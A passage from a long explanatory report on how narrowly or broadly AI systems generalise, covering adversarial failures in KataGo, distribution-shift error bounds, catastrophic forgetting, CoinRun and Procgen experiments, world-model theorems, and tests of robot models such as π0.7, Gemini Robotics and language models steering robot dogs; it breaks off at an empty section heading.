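They also found an attack without rings. Go has a rule against recreating an earlier board position, and this rule almost never affects which move is best. The new attacker sets up a rare position where the rule does matter. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, which the rule forbids. When the developer changed the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same, even though the rule was one of its inputs. Ignoring the rule had done almost no harm to its play in ordinary games.

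These opponents searched hard for weaknesses, and KataGo remains far better than people at ordinary Go. But the failures occurred within the one game it was trained on, and fixing one version of the ring attack gave little protection against the next. If a superhuman player can miss an idea that beginners grasp at once, its strength at Go is poor evidence that it has learned ideas it could apply to other tasks.

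### A limit on error when the situations change

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. The computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved how far error can rise after such a shift. Their result concerns classifiers, which answer yes or no about each input. In the notation of *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), with one symbol changed, it is

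$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

- $\epsilon_T(h)$ is the share of wrong answers that classifier $h$ gives on the target task.
- $\epsilon_S(h)$ is its share of wrong answers on the source task, where it trained.
- $d(S,T)$ is the distance between the situations in the two tasks.
- $\lambda$ is the smallest total error, adding both tasks together, that any single classifier of the permitted kind could achieve.

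*Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) defines the distance between a source task and a target task by how often two classifiers disagree on each. The distance is twice the largest gap between these two rates that any pair of classifiers can produce, so half the distance is at most 1. If two classifiers give the same answer to every source example but disagree on 75 per cent of target examples, half the distance is at least 0.75. No one can tell from source examples alone which of the two is right for the target. CoinRun has the same problem, because going right and getting the coin always coincided in training.

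$\lambda$ is large when the tasks call for opposite answers to similar inputs, as Keepaway and Giveaway did. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes Ben-David and colleagues' conclusion that in this case "there is no classifier that performs well on both". Making the network represent the two tasks more similarly doesn't necessarily help. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that one such method produced a much higher $\lambda$ than an ordinary pretrained network, which suggests that the method also removed information needed for the right answers.

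Here is an example with invented numbers. A network looks at a picture and decides whether the robot should kick the object in front of it. It learned this on one soccer field:

| | Another soccer field | A sports hall with a different ball | A kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the original field | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Half the distance | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Best joint error ($\lambda$) | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
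| **Limit on the new error** | **0.09** | **0.40** | **1.17** |

By the formula, the network's error rate will be at most 9 per cent on another field and at most 117 per cent in the kitchen. The kitchen limit is meaningless because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. Even a limit of 50 per cent would be of no use, since tossing a coin gives that error rate. More soccer practice would hardly help, because it can reduce only the first term of the formula, and perfect play on the original field would lower the kitchen limit only from 117 to 115 per cent.

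The formula gives only an upper limit, so the network could still succeed in the kitchen even if that limit is too high to guarantee anything. The formula also doesn't account for the fact that a robot's actions determine what it senses next, so one mistake can take it into situations even further from its training.

### Learning a second task can erase the first

Training the same network on one task after another can make it worse at the earlier tasks, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. A network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights, and training on a second task changes those weights in whatever way improves the second task. If training no longer includes examples of the first task, nothing counteracts the damage to it.

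Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured it on physical robot arms. A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy built on a network that has already learned from large amounts of images and text. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The researchers taught one such model five tasks in order, from 500 human demonstrations of each. They scored it out of 100 at the end, giving credit for partly completed tasks:

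| Task, in order of training | Model trained on this task alone | Five tasks in order | Five tasks in order, with old examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 97.5 | 0 | 95 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 4 | 52 | 32 | 96 |
| 5 | 85 | 85 | 95 |
| **Average** | **86.9** | **31.4** | **97.2** |

The model scored an average of 99 on the first four tasks just after learning each one, but only 18 at the end. Training on earlier tasks did help with later ones. Just after learning each of tasks 2 to 5, the model scored an average of 11.6 points more than models trained on one task alone, though almost all of that gain came from task 4. So the same training can help a model learn new tasks and erase most of its ability at old ones.

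Mixing old examples into the training data, known as *replay*, prevented the forgetting. Keeping 2 per cent of the old demonstrations was enough, provided the model was trained on them often. When only one training batch in twenty came from old tasks, the model still lost about 21 points on average.

Broad earlier training makes replay more effective. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares pretrained models with small networks that started from random settings, on sequences of ten simulated tasks. With replay of 2 per cent of the old data, the pretrained models lost about 10 to 20 percentage points of success on earlier tasks, while the small networks lost 40 to 50. Without replay, the pretrained models lost about 70 to 75 points on one set of tasks. A little retraining quickly restored their performance, which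 suggests that much of the knowledge had survived in the weights.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports an exception to the need for old data. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train pretrained robot models on one task after another, without replaying data from earlier tasks, and the models forgot little. When the researchers trained the models to copy demonstrations instead, the forgetting returned. Copying pushes a model towards the demonstrated action even if the model would almost never have chosen it, while reinforcement learning builds on actions the model already tries, so it tends to change the model less. Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests make forgetting look milder than it is, because the tasks are very similar and may overlap with the pretraining data.

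Forgetting is therefore more of a practical obstacle than a permanent limit. Still, if an engineer retrained the OP3's soccer network only to carry parcels, it would probably forget soccer and become another narrow network.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, a mathematical result from the 1990s, implies that no learning method does better than any other on cases it has not seen, when results are averaged over all conceivable problems. This can look like proof that no system could ever be general.

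Suppose a robot can face four situations, and a task specifies whether it should kick or wait in each. There are $2^4 = 16$ possible tasks. Once the robot has been told the right action in three of the situations, two tasks remain possible, one in which it should kick in the fourth situation and one in which it should wait. If all 16 tasks are equally likely, any guess about the fourth situation has a 50% chance of being right, whatever learning method the robot uses.

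The argument depends on treating all tasks as equally likely, and almost all conceivable tasks have no pattern. With 100 situations there are $2^{100}$ possible tasks, and each can be written as a list of 100 ones and zeros. Fewer than one task in 500 has a description at least ten digits shorter than its list, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tasks.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that real-world data can usually be compressed a great deal, and that seemingly unrelated problems can share the same structure. For example, a soccer ball and a dropped cup obey the same gravity. Legg and Hutter's formula for measuring intelligence makes a similar assumption by giving simple environments more weight. A system can do well on a huge range of structured problems and poorly on patternless ones, which nobody needs it to solve.

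The theorem shows that every learner has to favour some patterns over others. This applies equally to people, so it cannot explain why soccer robots in particular are narrow.

### More varied training

If narrowness comes from regularities peculiar to the training task, varying the task should reduce it. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, created CoinRun to test this. A program generates as many levels as the researchers want, always with the coin at the far right. They gave every network the same total amount of practice and changed only the number of different levels. They did the same with randomly generated mazes. The table shows the percentage of levels solved:

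| Number of training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 99.4 |

Networks trained on 100 CoinRun levels scored nearly perfectly on those levels but failed a third of new ones, because they had largely memorized what to do. With 16,000 training levels, memorizing was no longer the easiest way to earn the reward, and the gap between scores on training levels and new levels almost disappeared. Scores on the training levels alone would not have shown this difference. A smaller network needed still more variety, and solved only 87.6 per cent of new levels after training on 16,000.

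The next year, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test with Procgen, a set of 16 such games. Networks had to train on up to 10,000 levels before they could play new levels as well as familiar ones. The researchers also trained networks on levels that always came in the same order, as they do in many Atari games. These networks got through the first several levels in most games, but when the levels came in random order, the researchers found that the networks had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

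Varied training helps a system generalize only across the features that vary. The network in the 2023 replication trained on 100,000 different CoinRun levels, far more than it needed to handle new layouts, but it still ran past the coin because the coin had been in the same place in every training level.

The researchers trained a separate network for each of the 16 Procgen games, so no network learned a second game, and even the best results are what Chollet calls local generalisation. The experiments show that more varied training lets a network handle a wider range of situations within a game, but they can't show whether training on a variety of whole tasks has a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that the failures described here come from narrow training rather than from neural networks as such.

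### What a system with many goals has to learn

The Schema Network coped with altered versions of Breakout because it had learned how the game works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, any agent that can achieve enough different goals must have learned something similar, which the paper calls a *world model*. This is an estimate of how likely each action in each situation is to lead to each possible next situation.

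Their agent receives a goal made up of as many as $n$ steps, such as "reach the ball, then the goal line". It need not be perfect. If the best possible agent would achieve the goal with a certain probability, this one must achieve it with at least $1-\delta$ times that probability. Anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can then work out each true probability $P$ to within

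$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a kick succeeds half the time, and the agent does at least 90 per cent as well as the best possible agent. If it can handle goals with 11 steps, the estimate of the kick's success rate is off by at most 0.24. The maximum error falls to 0.07 with 101 steps and 0.02 with 1,001. An agent that manages long goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it fails fairly often.

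The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals it can't achieve together. In a simplified case, one goal is to score with more than five of its next ten kicks, and the other is to score with five or fewer. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely, so its choice shows whether a kick succeeds more than about half the time. Changing the number five until the choice flips gives a closer estimate of the probability of scoring.

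The theorem assumes that:

- there are finitely many situations, and the agent can get from any of them to any other;
- the agent can observe the whole situation and has at least two actions;
- the probabilities never change;
- the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

Most of these assumptions don't hold in a soccer match. A camera doesn't show everything, opponents change their tactics, and a robot that breaks the gears in its knees can't return to its earlier state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything and to agents that choose some of their actions at random. Richens and colleagues tested their method in a small artificial world with 20 situations and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's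 condition on competence, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The requirement does not apply to an agent whose goals all concern the next moment. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can behave perfectly while nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

An agent needs more knowledge to cope with a changed world than to pursue new goals in the same one. Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough distribution shifts must have learned what causes what. In Pong, for example, the ball and the computer's paddle move together, so a network can predict both without learning which one follows the other. If someone then freezes the paddle, a network that uses it to find the ball will get the ball's position wrong.

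The theorem shows that an agent "contains" a world model in the sense that an observer could reconstruct one from the agent's choices. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that even an ordinary policy can count as containing such a model implicitly. The theorem also holds in only one direction, so a system might have an excellent model of its world and still be unable to plan with it.

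The result still gives a reason to expect that training on many goals could produce ability beyond those goals. The proof requires only that an agent succeed at a fairly small set of simple either-or goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can't master some sets of simple tasks without learning enough about the world to handle, in principle, any other task in it. The OP3's soccer training did not include such a set, because the network had the same goal in every game and never had to choose between goals.

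## Robots trained on many tasks

Unlike the OP3's soccer network, some robots' networks have trained on hundreds of tasks, often with a written instruction telling the robot which one to do. These networks can help answer whether varying the whole task lets a network do tasks it never practised, which the CoinRun and Procgen experiments left open.

A test can differ from a robot's training in several ways. A robot that has learned to fold shirts might get an unfamiliar shirt, work in an unfamiliar house, use a different pair of arms, or have to do something other than folding. Success with an unfamiliar shirt is weak evidence that the robot could load a dishwasher, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless we know what the researchers kept out of the training data.

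### From a written instruction to a movement

Most of the recent robots use vision-language-action models, which first learn from images and text to tell a mug from a bowl and match each to its name. Engineers then train the models on recordings of robots at work, many made by people steering the robots by remote control. The man who devised a set of test tasks for humanoid robots explained in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that somebody steers a robot through a task hundreds of times.

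Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model from the company Physical Intelligence. It controls robots with one or two arms, some fixed in place and others on wheels, and all with simple two-fingered grippers. It works as follows:

1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, photograph the scene. The network receives these pictures, up to six earlier frames from each camera, and the positions of the robot's joints.
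2. A person gives a task, such as "clean the kitchen". A separate network of the same design can divide it into steps, such as "open the fridge door".
3. An image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look a few moments later. It makes a new picture when the step changes or after four seconds.
4. The main part of the network processes all this, and a smaller part turns the result into movements. The smaller part starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into a list of 50 commands for the arms.
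5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and then the network produces a new list.

Most of the robots carry out 50 commands a second, so each list covers one second.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded movements as probable as possible. In simplified form, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, C)\right]$$

Here $o$ is what the robot has just sensed, $C$ is the instruction and any other context, $a$ is the movement that followed in the recording, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the recordings. Because of the logarithm, raising the probability of a recorded movement from 0.01 to 0.1 counts as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, so training particularly emphasizes recorded movements to which the network assigns a low probability.

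The formula contains no reward. A soccer policy discovers its movements by trial and error, while a vision-language-action model mostly copies movements that a person or another robot has already made. The other differences from the OP3's network are just as large:

| | OP3 soccer network | π0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable weights | About 170,000 | About 5 billion |
| What it senses | 267 numbers, 12 of them about the ball, opponent and goals | Camera pictures and joint positions |
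| How a person sets the task | No way to do so | A written instruction, with or without a picture of the goal |
| What it learned from | Simulated soccer | Recordings of many robots and tasks, videos of people, and images and text from the web |
| What it controls | 20 joints of a walking robot | One or two arms, and in some robots a wheeled base |

If someone asks π0.7 to push a cardboard box, the box appears in the pictures and the network already connects the word with such objects. This removes two of the obstacles that stopped the OP3. The network still has to turn the request into the right joint movements, which it can't learn from text and images on the web.

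### One network for hundreds of tasks

DeepMind's Gato was an early attempt to fit many tasks into one network. According to *A Generalist Agent* (2022), it learned 604 tasks with a single set of weights, including playing Atari games, describing pictures, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. The researchers converted words, pictures, button presses and joint forces into one long sequence of symbols, then trained the network to predict the ones it would have to produce, much as a language model predicts words.

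Gato was clearly less narrow than AlphaZero, which needed a separate network for each of its three games. Gato's results on 604 tasks show that very different tasks can share the same weights. But it had trained on all of those tasks, so its ability to do a task outside that set would have to be tested separately.

*RoboCat* (2023) describes such a test, in which a network trained on 240 tasks had to learn 13 more. The researchers *fine-tuned* it, meaning they trained it briefly on each new task, using 100 to 1,000 demonstrations given by remote control. The fine-tuned robot could then produce more recordings by itself, which the researchers added to the training data for the next version. A few hundred demonstrations are far less practice than the OP3's two and a half simulated years, but they showed the network how to do the task, which the OP3 had to work out for itself.

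Robot recordings are expensive to make, so researchers have also tried sharing them. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) combined 60 sets of recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Many earlier projects had used special methods to handle the differences between robots' bodies, but this project trained networks directly on the mixture. It found positive transfer, meaning that the networks did better with the other robots' data. In the Keepaway soccer drill, by contrast, transfer between tasks had depended on a mapping that people wrote by hand.

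### Unfamiliar homes, objects and instructions

Physical Intelligence trained an earlier model, π0.5, on data from about 104 homes and then tested it in others. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) report that the model put clothes in laundry baskets, tidied objects away and made beds in the new homes. It did almost as well as a model trained in the test homes, although it often failed at the first try. The CoinRun networks needed thousands of levels, but a hundred homes may have been enough for π0.5 because its network had already learned from the web what household objects look like.

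Its successor, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a home it had never seen, but it had already practised folding extensively.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They gave it 14 series of three to six instructions for tasks such as tidying objects, using furniture and wiping up spills. It followed many more instructions correctly than π0.5 or π0.6 did. But its training data are so broad that the researchers found it hard to tell how new the instructions were to it.

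The researchers wrote some deliberately odd instructions. The older models could follow "pick up the spoon" but did much worse when asked for the object that someone would use to eat soup. π0.7 handled such requests considerably better, and better still when it was given generated pictures of the goal. The robot's movement is nearly the same in both cases, so this is mainly evidence that knowledge of language can carry over into what a robot does.

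The researchers also tested whether the robot would follow instructions that contradicted its training recordings. In those recordings, robots that cleared a table always put the rubbish in the bin and the dishes in a tub. A network can learn to do this from the pictures alone and ignore the instruction, just as the CoinRun networks learned to run right and ignore the coin. When the researchers asked for the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub, π0.7 did much better than its predecessors. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the recordings only showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. It depended heavily on the generated pictures for this task.

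### A familiar task with different arms

B-Human had to retrain its walking networks when it changed robots. Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could fold shirts on a different robot without retraining. People had recorded the folding on a pair of small, light arms. The researchers then had it fold shirts with two UR5e industrial arms, which are much longer and heavier. Nobody had recorded any laundry folding on these arms.

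Using generated goal pictures, the robot folded the shirt in 80 per cent of trials. Ten experienced human operators, steering the UR5e arms by remote control, succeeded in 80.6 per cent of their first attempts. They had used the smaller robot a great deal but had never folded a shirt with this one. When partly finished shirts are counted too, the operators completed 90.9 per cent of the task on average and the model 85.6 per cent.

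π0.7 also changed its technique. Operators of the small arms usually tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but with the UR5e the model gripped from straight above, which suits the position of the larger arms. In another test, it had to put a shirt in a bag. The small robot had used one arm to hold the bag open, while a single UR5e could reach high enough to drop the shirt in without help.

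π0.7 had seen UR5e arms doing other jobs in training, however, so only the combination of this robot with this task was new. Arms on a fixed or wheeled base also don't have to keep their balance, which is much of what B-Human's networks had to relearn. And the comparison with people covers only their first attempts. An operator who spent an afternoon folding shirts with the UR5e would probably improve, while the model would need more training.

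Google DeepMind has worked on getting models to control robot bodies they have never controlled before. Its models use a technique called "motion transfer", which it developed for Gemini Robotics 1.5. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) states that a small version of the newer model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has a very different shape, other sensors or a different number of joints. Taylor and colleagues calculated how much earlier training saved for Keepaway, but nobody can do the same here because Parada does not compare the model with a network that learns from the same examples without earlier training.

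Gemini Robotics 2 can also control a whole humanoid, including the legs. When someone asks the Apollo 2 robot to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf, it walks to the table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin. A soccer policy moves a similar body quickly but can't respond to requests like this. DeepMind's own figures show that robots running Gemini Robotics 2 are slow and clumsy at the most intricate tasks, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

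### Tasks that nobody demonstrated

π0.7 can do some short tasks for which Physical Intelligence had collected no robot data. From an instruction alone, it pressed down the plunger of a coffee maker, scooped rice into a cooker, spun a desk fan and wiped a pair of headphones. Ai and colleagues put its success rate at 60 to 80 per cent for unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar pairings of task and robot, and often above 90 per cent for tasks in the training data.

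π0.7 could not do longer tasks this way. Using an air fryer to cook a sweet potato takes up to five minutes and has several stages, and the robot failed when simply asked to do it. It succeeded when a person gave it one instruction at a time, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer", which the researchers called coaching. They then used the recorded instructions to train another network to give the same kind of guidance, and the robot did about as well without the person. Neither the coaching nor the training required anyone to move the robot's arms by remote control.

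π0.7 needed step-by-step instructions, whereas the people in Gick and Holyoak's experiment needed only a hint. The coach decided what to do and in which order, and the robot supplied the movements. Still, talking a robot through a task takes much less work than recording hundreds of demonstrations, and it lets someone who can't program teach a robot something new.

Ai and colleagues also tested whether these abilities came from the variety of tasks. They trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of the robot data that contained the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. The first version did much worse at the short unfamiliar tasks, while the second still did well.

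This is the most direct evidence in the paper that practising many tasks helps with others, but it has two possible explanations. The network may have learned something general about handling objects from the variety in its training. Or the most varied recordings may have been the most likely to include something close to the test, since a robot that has already wiped a hundred different things has very little to learn to wipe headphones.

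The researchers acknowledge this difficulty. Their data include so many scenes that a related skill may appear under another label or as part of another job, and videos of people and recordings from other laboratories showed similar kitchen appliances. They argue that this kind of generalisation consists of recombining familiar skills, and that whether a behaviour is wholly new makes little practical difference to the user. That is reasonable for a user who wants a potato cooked, but the distinction matters more for predicting how far the ability will extend, because a robot that recombines what it has practised will fail when a task needs a movement unlike any in its data.

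π0.7 comes close to what Chollet called broad generalisation, but his example was a robot that can walk into a random kitchen and make coffee. π0.7 has worked in unfamiliar kitchens and it has made espresso, which it had practised. Chollet's test requires both at once, with whatever coffee machine happens to be there.

### When tasks interfere with each other

Adding tasks or data can also make a network worse, because an adjustment that helps with one task may harm another. Even recordings of a single task can conflict. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that learns the average path will knock the cup over.

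Vision-language-action models largely avoid the mistake of averaging the recorded paths. They start from random numbers and refine them, so they can settle on one of the paths. But a network that copies all its recordings will also copy the clumsy ones.

Ai and colleagues measured this effect with laundry. They ranked their recordings by speed and quality, and trained networks on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent, and on all of them. Adding the poorer recordings could make the networks worse. They then trained four more networks with labels stating how long each attempt took, how good it was on a scale of 1 to 5, and where the robot made a mistake. These networks kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell. When the robot is in use, the engineers ask for quality 5 and no mistakes.

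The laundry experiment varied the quality of the data, not the number of tasks. Training on several tasks can either help or hurt performance. Ye and colleagues' soccer skills interfered with each other until the researchers kept parts of the training separate. Zhu and colleagues' model, trained with old examples mixed in, did better at five tasks than models that each learned only one.

Ben-David and colleagues' formula suggests a reason. Tasks conflict when similar inputs require different responses, and a clear instruction makes the inputs different. A robot at the same cluttered table might be told to "throw away the cup" or "put the cup in the sink", and a network that uses the words can learn both. Quality labels work the same way, by separating good and bad responses to the same scene. But instructions help only if the network uses them. Earlier vision-language-action models often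 struggled even with instructions they had trained on, unless engineers fine-tuned the models for a particular task.

### Comparisons with specialists

A general network can perform as well as a specialist. Physical Intelligence had previously used reinforcement learning to train separate versions of an older model to make espresso, build boxes and fold laundry. π0.7 matched them at all three tasks, and completed more boxes and more laundry per hour. But its training data included recordings of these specialists, and π0.7 did worse when the researchers left out the recordings of robots' own attempts. So some of the general model's skill comes from specialists that researchers had to train first.

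Rivière and Denain summarize a larger comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, which ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. A model with broad earlier training matched or beat single-task networks on nearly all tasks. Toyota had fine-tuned the broad model, so the result supports broad training as a starting point more than it supports using one network for everything. Engineers still rely on fine-tuning for the hardest tasks, and it can take a lot of data. DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe in an easy arrangement, and the robot succeeded 70 per cent of the time. For a messier arrangement, DeepMind used 3,000 demonstrations, and the robot succeeded 40 per cent of the time.

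A vision-language-action model is a specialist compared with an ordinary language model. Anthropic found that such a model handled objects better alone than when a language model supervised it, except in tasks it could not do alone.

Google DeepMind announced a newer model in November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) presents it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model so far. In a proof of concept at Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany, an Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. The new model controlled the arms and hands while another model kept track of the work, and together they succeeded 96 per cent of the time. DeepMind has not disclosed how many attempts the robot made or how long the task took, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics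 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026).

The factory test was a serious trial of reliability on working production lines, but it covered only one planned task, sorting brackets. If the 96 per cent applies to each bracket separately, a container of ten would be entirely correct about two times in three ($0.96^{10} \approx 0.66$).

DeepMind also tested the model in its laboratory on more than 200 tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Success rates were 30 to 100 per cent higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. These are large relative gains, but a doubling could mean a rise from 20 to 40 per cent or from 45 to 90.

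### Robots at work

For Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain assessed how well the best robot of any kind could do each of 14 jobs in February 2026:

| Stage | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
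| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Trial use | Transporting a person through a building; delivering food |
| Regular commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse; inspecting things underwater |

The jobs in the last two rows mostly involve moving around or picking things up, and engineers can build a separate machine for each. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that handles items ranging from books to bags of sweets, works in an area without people and signals for help when it can't handle an item. DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 per cent were good enough, but the job was limited to simple, uniform items.

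Rivière and Denain consider poor transfer the main obstacle to wider use. Most demonstrations show a robot that engineers fine-tuned for one task in one place, and the reviewers advise against assuming that it would work elsewhere without testing. They found good evidence of transfer to new homes and objects for only two household jobs, laundry and tidying. No robot had used its existing cooking skills to learn a new recipe from a few demonstrations. They also listed unfamiliar appliances as an open problem, on which π0.7 made partial progress two months later by using an air fryer with coaching.

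The robots typically take three to ten times as long as a person, but their slowness matters less because they can work 20 hours a day, or fold the laundry while the owner is out.

Robots also need more generality in some workplaces than in others. A factory can arrange its bins and lighting around a machine, and an industrial arm that welds the same joint thousands of times doesn't need to be able to fold shirts. In a home, people buy new pans and move the furniture, and nobody wants to retrain a robot each time. A household robot that succeeds 80 per cent of the time in unfamiliar situations may therefore be more useful than one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time in a single kitchen, if its failures are harmless and it can try again.

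## Language models that control robots, and narrow training added to a general model

Vision-language-action models train on robot recordings, but some researchers connect an ordinary language model to a robot without this training. Such a model has been trained on vast amounts of text, and usually pictures, to follow instructions on almost any subject. Unlike a soccer policy, it starts with broad knowledge but still needs a way to move the robot.

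### Ways to connect the two

The idea is older than ChatGPT. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes SayCan, a system that Google researchers released in April 2022. Its language model could work out that cleaning up a spill starts with getting a rag, but other software had to move the robot. Researchers have since tried giving language models more of the work:

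| What the language model produces | What turns this into movement |
|---|---|
| A force or angle for every joint, many times a second | The motors, sometimes with a simple controller |
| A position for the gripper | *Inverse kinematics*, a standard calculation of the joint angles that put the gripper there |
| A program that reads the sensors and sets the joints | The program, which runs without the model |
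| A reward and a training schedule | Reinforcement learning, which produces a policy |
| A speed and direction, or a decision on a proposed movement | A controller or vision-language-action model that somebody trained earlier |

Speed is the main difficulty when a language model sets a robot's joints directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports that a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to stay upright, while a language model that answers without reasoning first produces one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is hundreds of times too slow. Having the model write a program avoids the problem, because the model thinks once and the program then runs at full speed. Researchers can also pause the simulator while the model thinks, to measure what it could do if it were faster, but they can't pause a real robot mid-step.

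### What happened when models had to move the joints

In a study for Anthropic, Berman and colleagues tested twelve language models with all these kinds of control. The hardest robot to control was the Unitree G1, the humanoid that other researchers have taught to shoot at a goal. No model ever got a simulated G1 up from the floor. The four-legged Unitree Go2 has 12 joints, compared with the G1's 29, and the best models wrote programs that balanced it for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show that it was stable.

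The models did much better when they steered the Go2 through a pretrained walking controller. They sent the controller a speed and a direction and received pictures from the robot's camera. On eleven tasks, including finding a table marked with a blue X and getting through a maze, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 54 points out of 100. The models now failed mostly because they lost track of where the robot was. Adding a line of text that gave the robot's heading in degrees improved performance in every configuration the researchers tried. On a real Go2, no model could complete one loop of the office corridors, and one model charged at a glass door because it had seen the target's reflection in the glass.

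A robot arm fixed in place doesn't have to balance, so Berman and colleagues let the models choose the gripper's movements. But the best model completed only 5.5 per cent of simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. The researchers then added a cursor that the model could move over the camera picture to identify an object and read its distance. Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent, apparently because much of its trouble had been in locating things precisely.

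All the models did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model, although Mythos Preview often replaced movements that would have worked. Mythos Preview was the only model to complete a significant share of three new tasks that the vision-language-action model could never do by itself.

### Programming a robot dog

In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of employees, none of them robotics experts, to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1 and the other had only the internet. Opus 4.1 could not have done the job alone, since it got stuck on connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and no human programmers. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. The model's times are averages of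 three trials:

| | Team without Claude | Team with Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| All five tasks | Did not finish | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was at least ten times faster than the teams on each of these tasks. All of them were preparations for fetching: connecting to the camera and the laser scanner, writing a program to steer the robot, tracking its path and recognising the ball. The teams were beginners, so an experienced roboticist would have narrowed the gap.

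None of the programs that the employees or Opus 4.7 wrote in the two experiments fetched the ball properly. Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. When the employees steered the robot by hand, they learned with practice to nudge the ball back, adjusting each push according to the result of the last. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could do so too with more time and better tools.

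The robot dog came with its own walking software, so Opus 4.7 didn't have to control its legs directly. The model's strengths and weaknesses were roughly the reverse of a soccer policy's. The Booster T1's network can time the robot's steps to reach a rolling ball, but it would be unable to solve a problem like connecting to an unfamiliar camera.

### GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller

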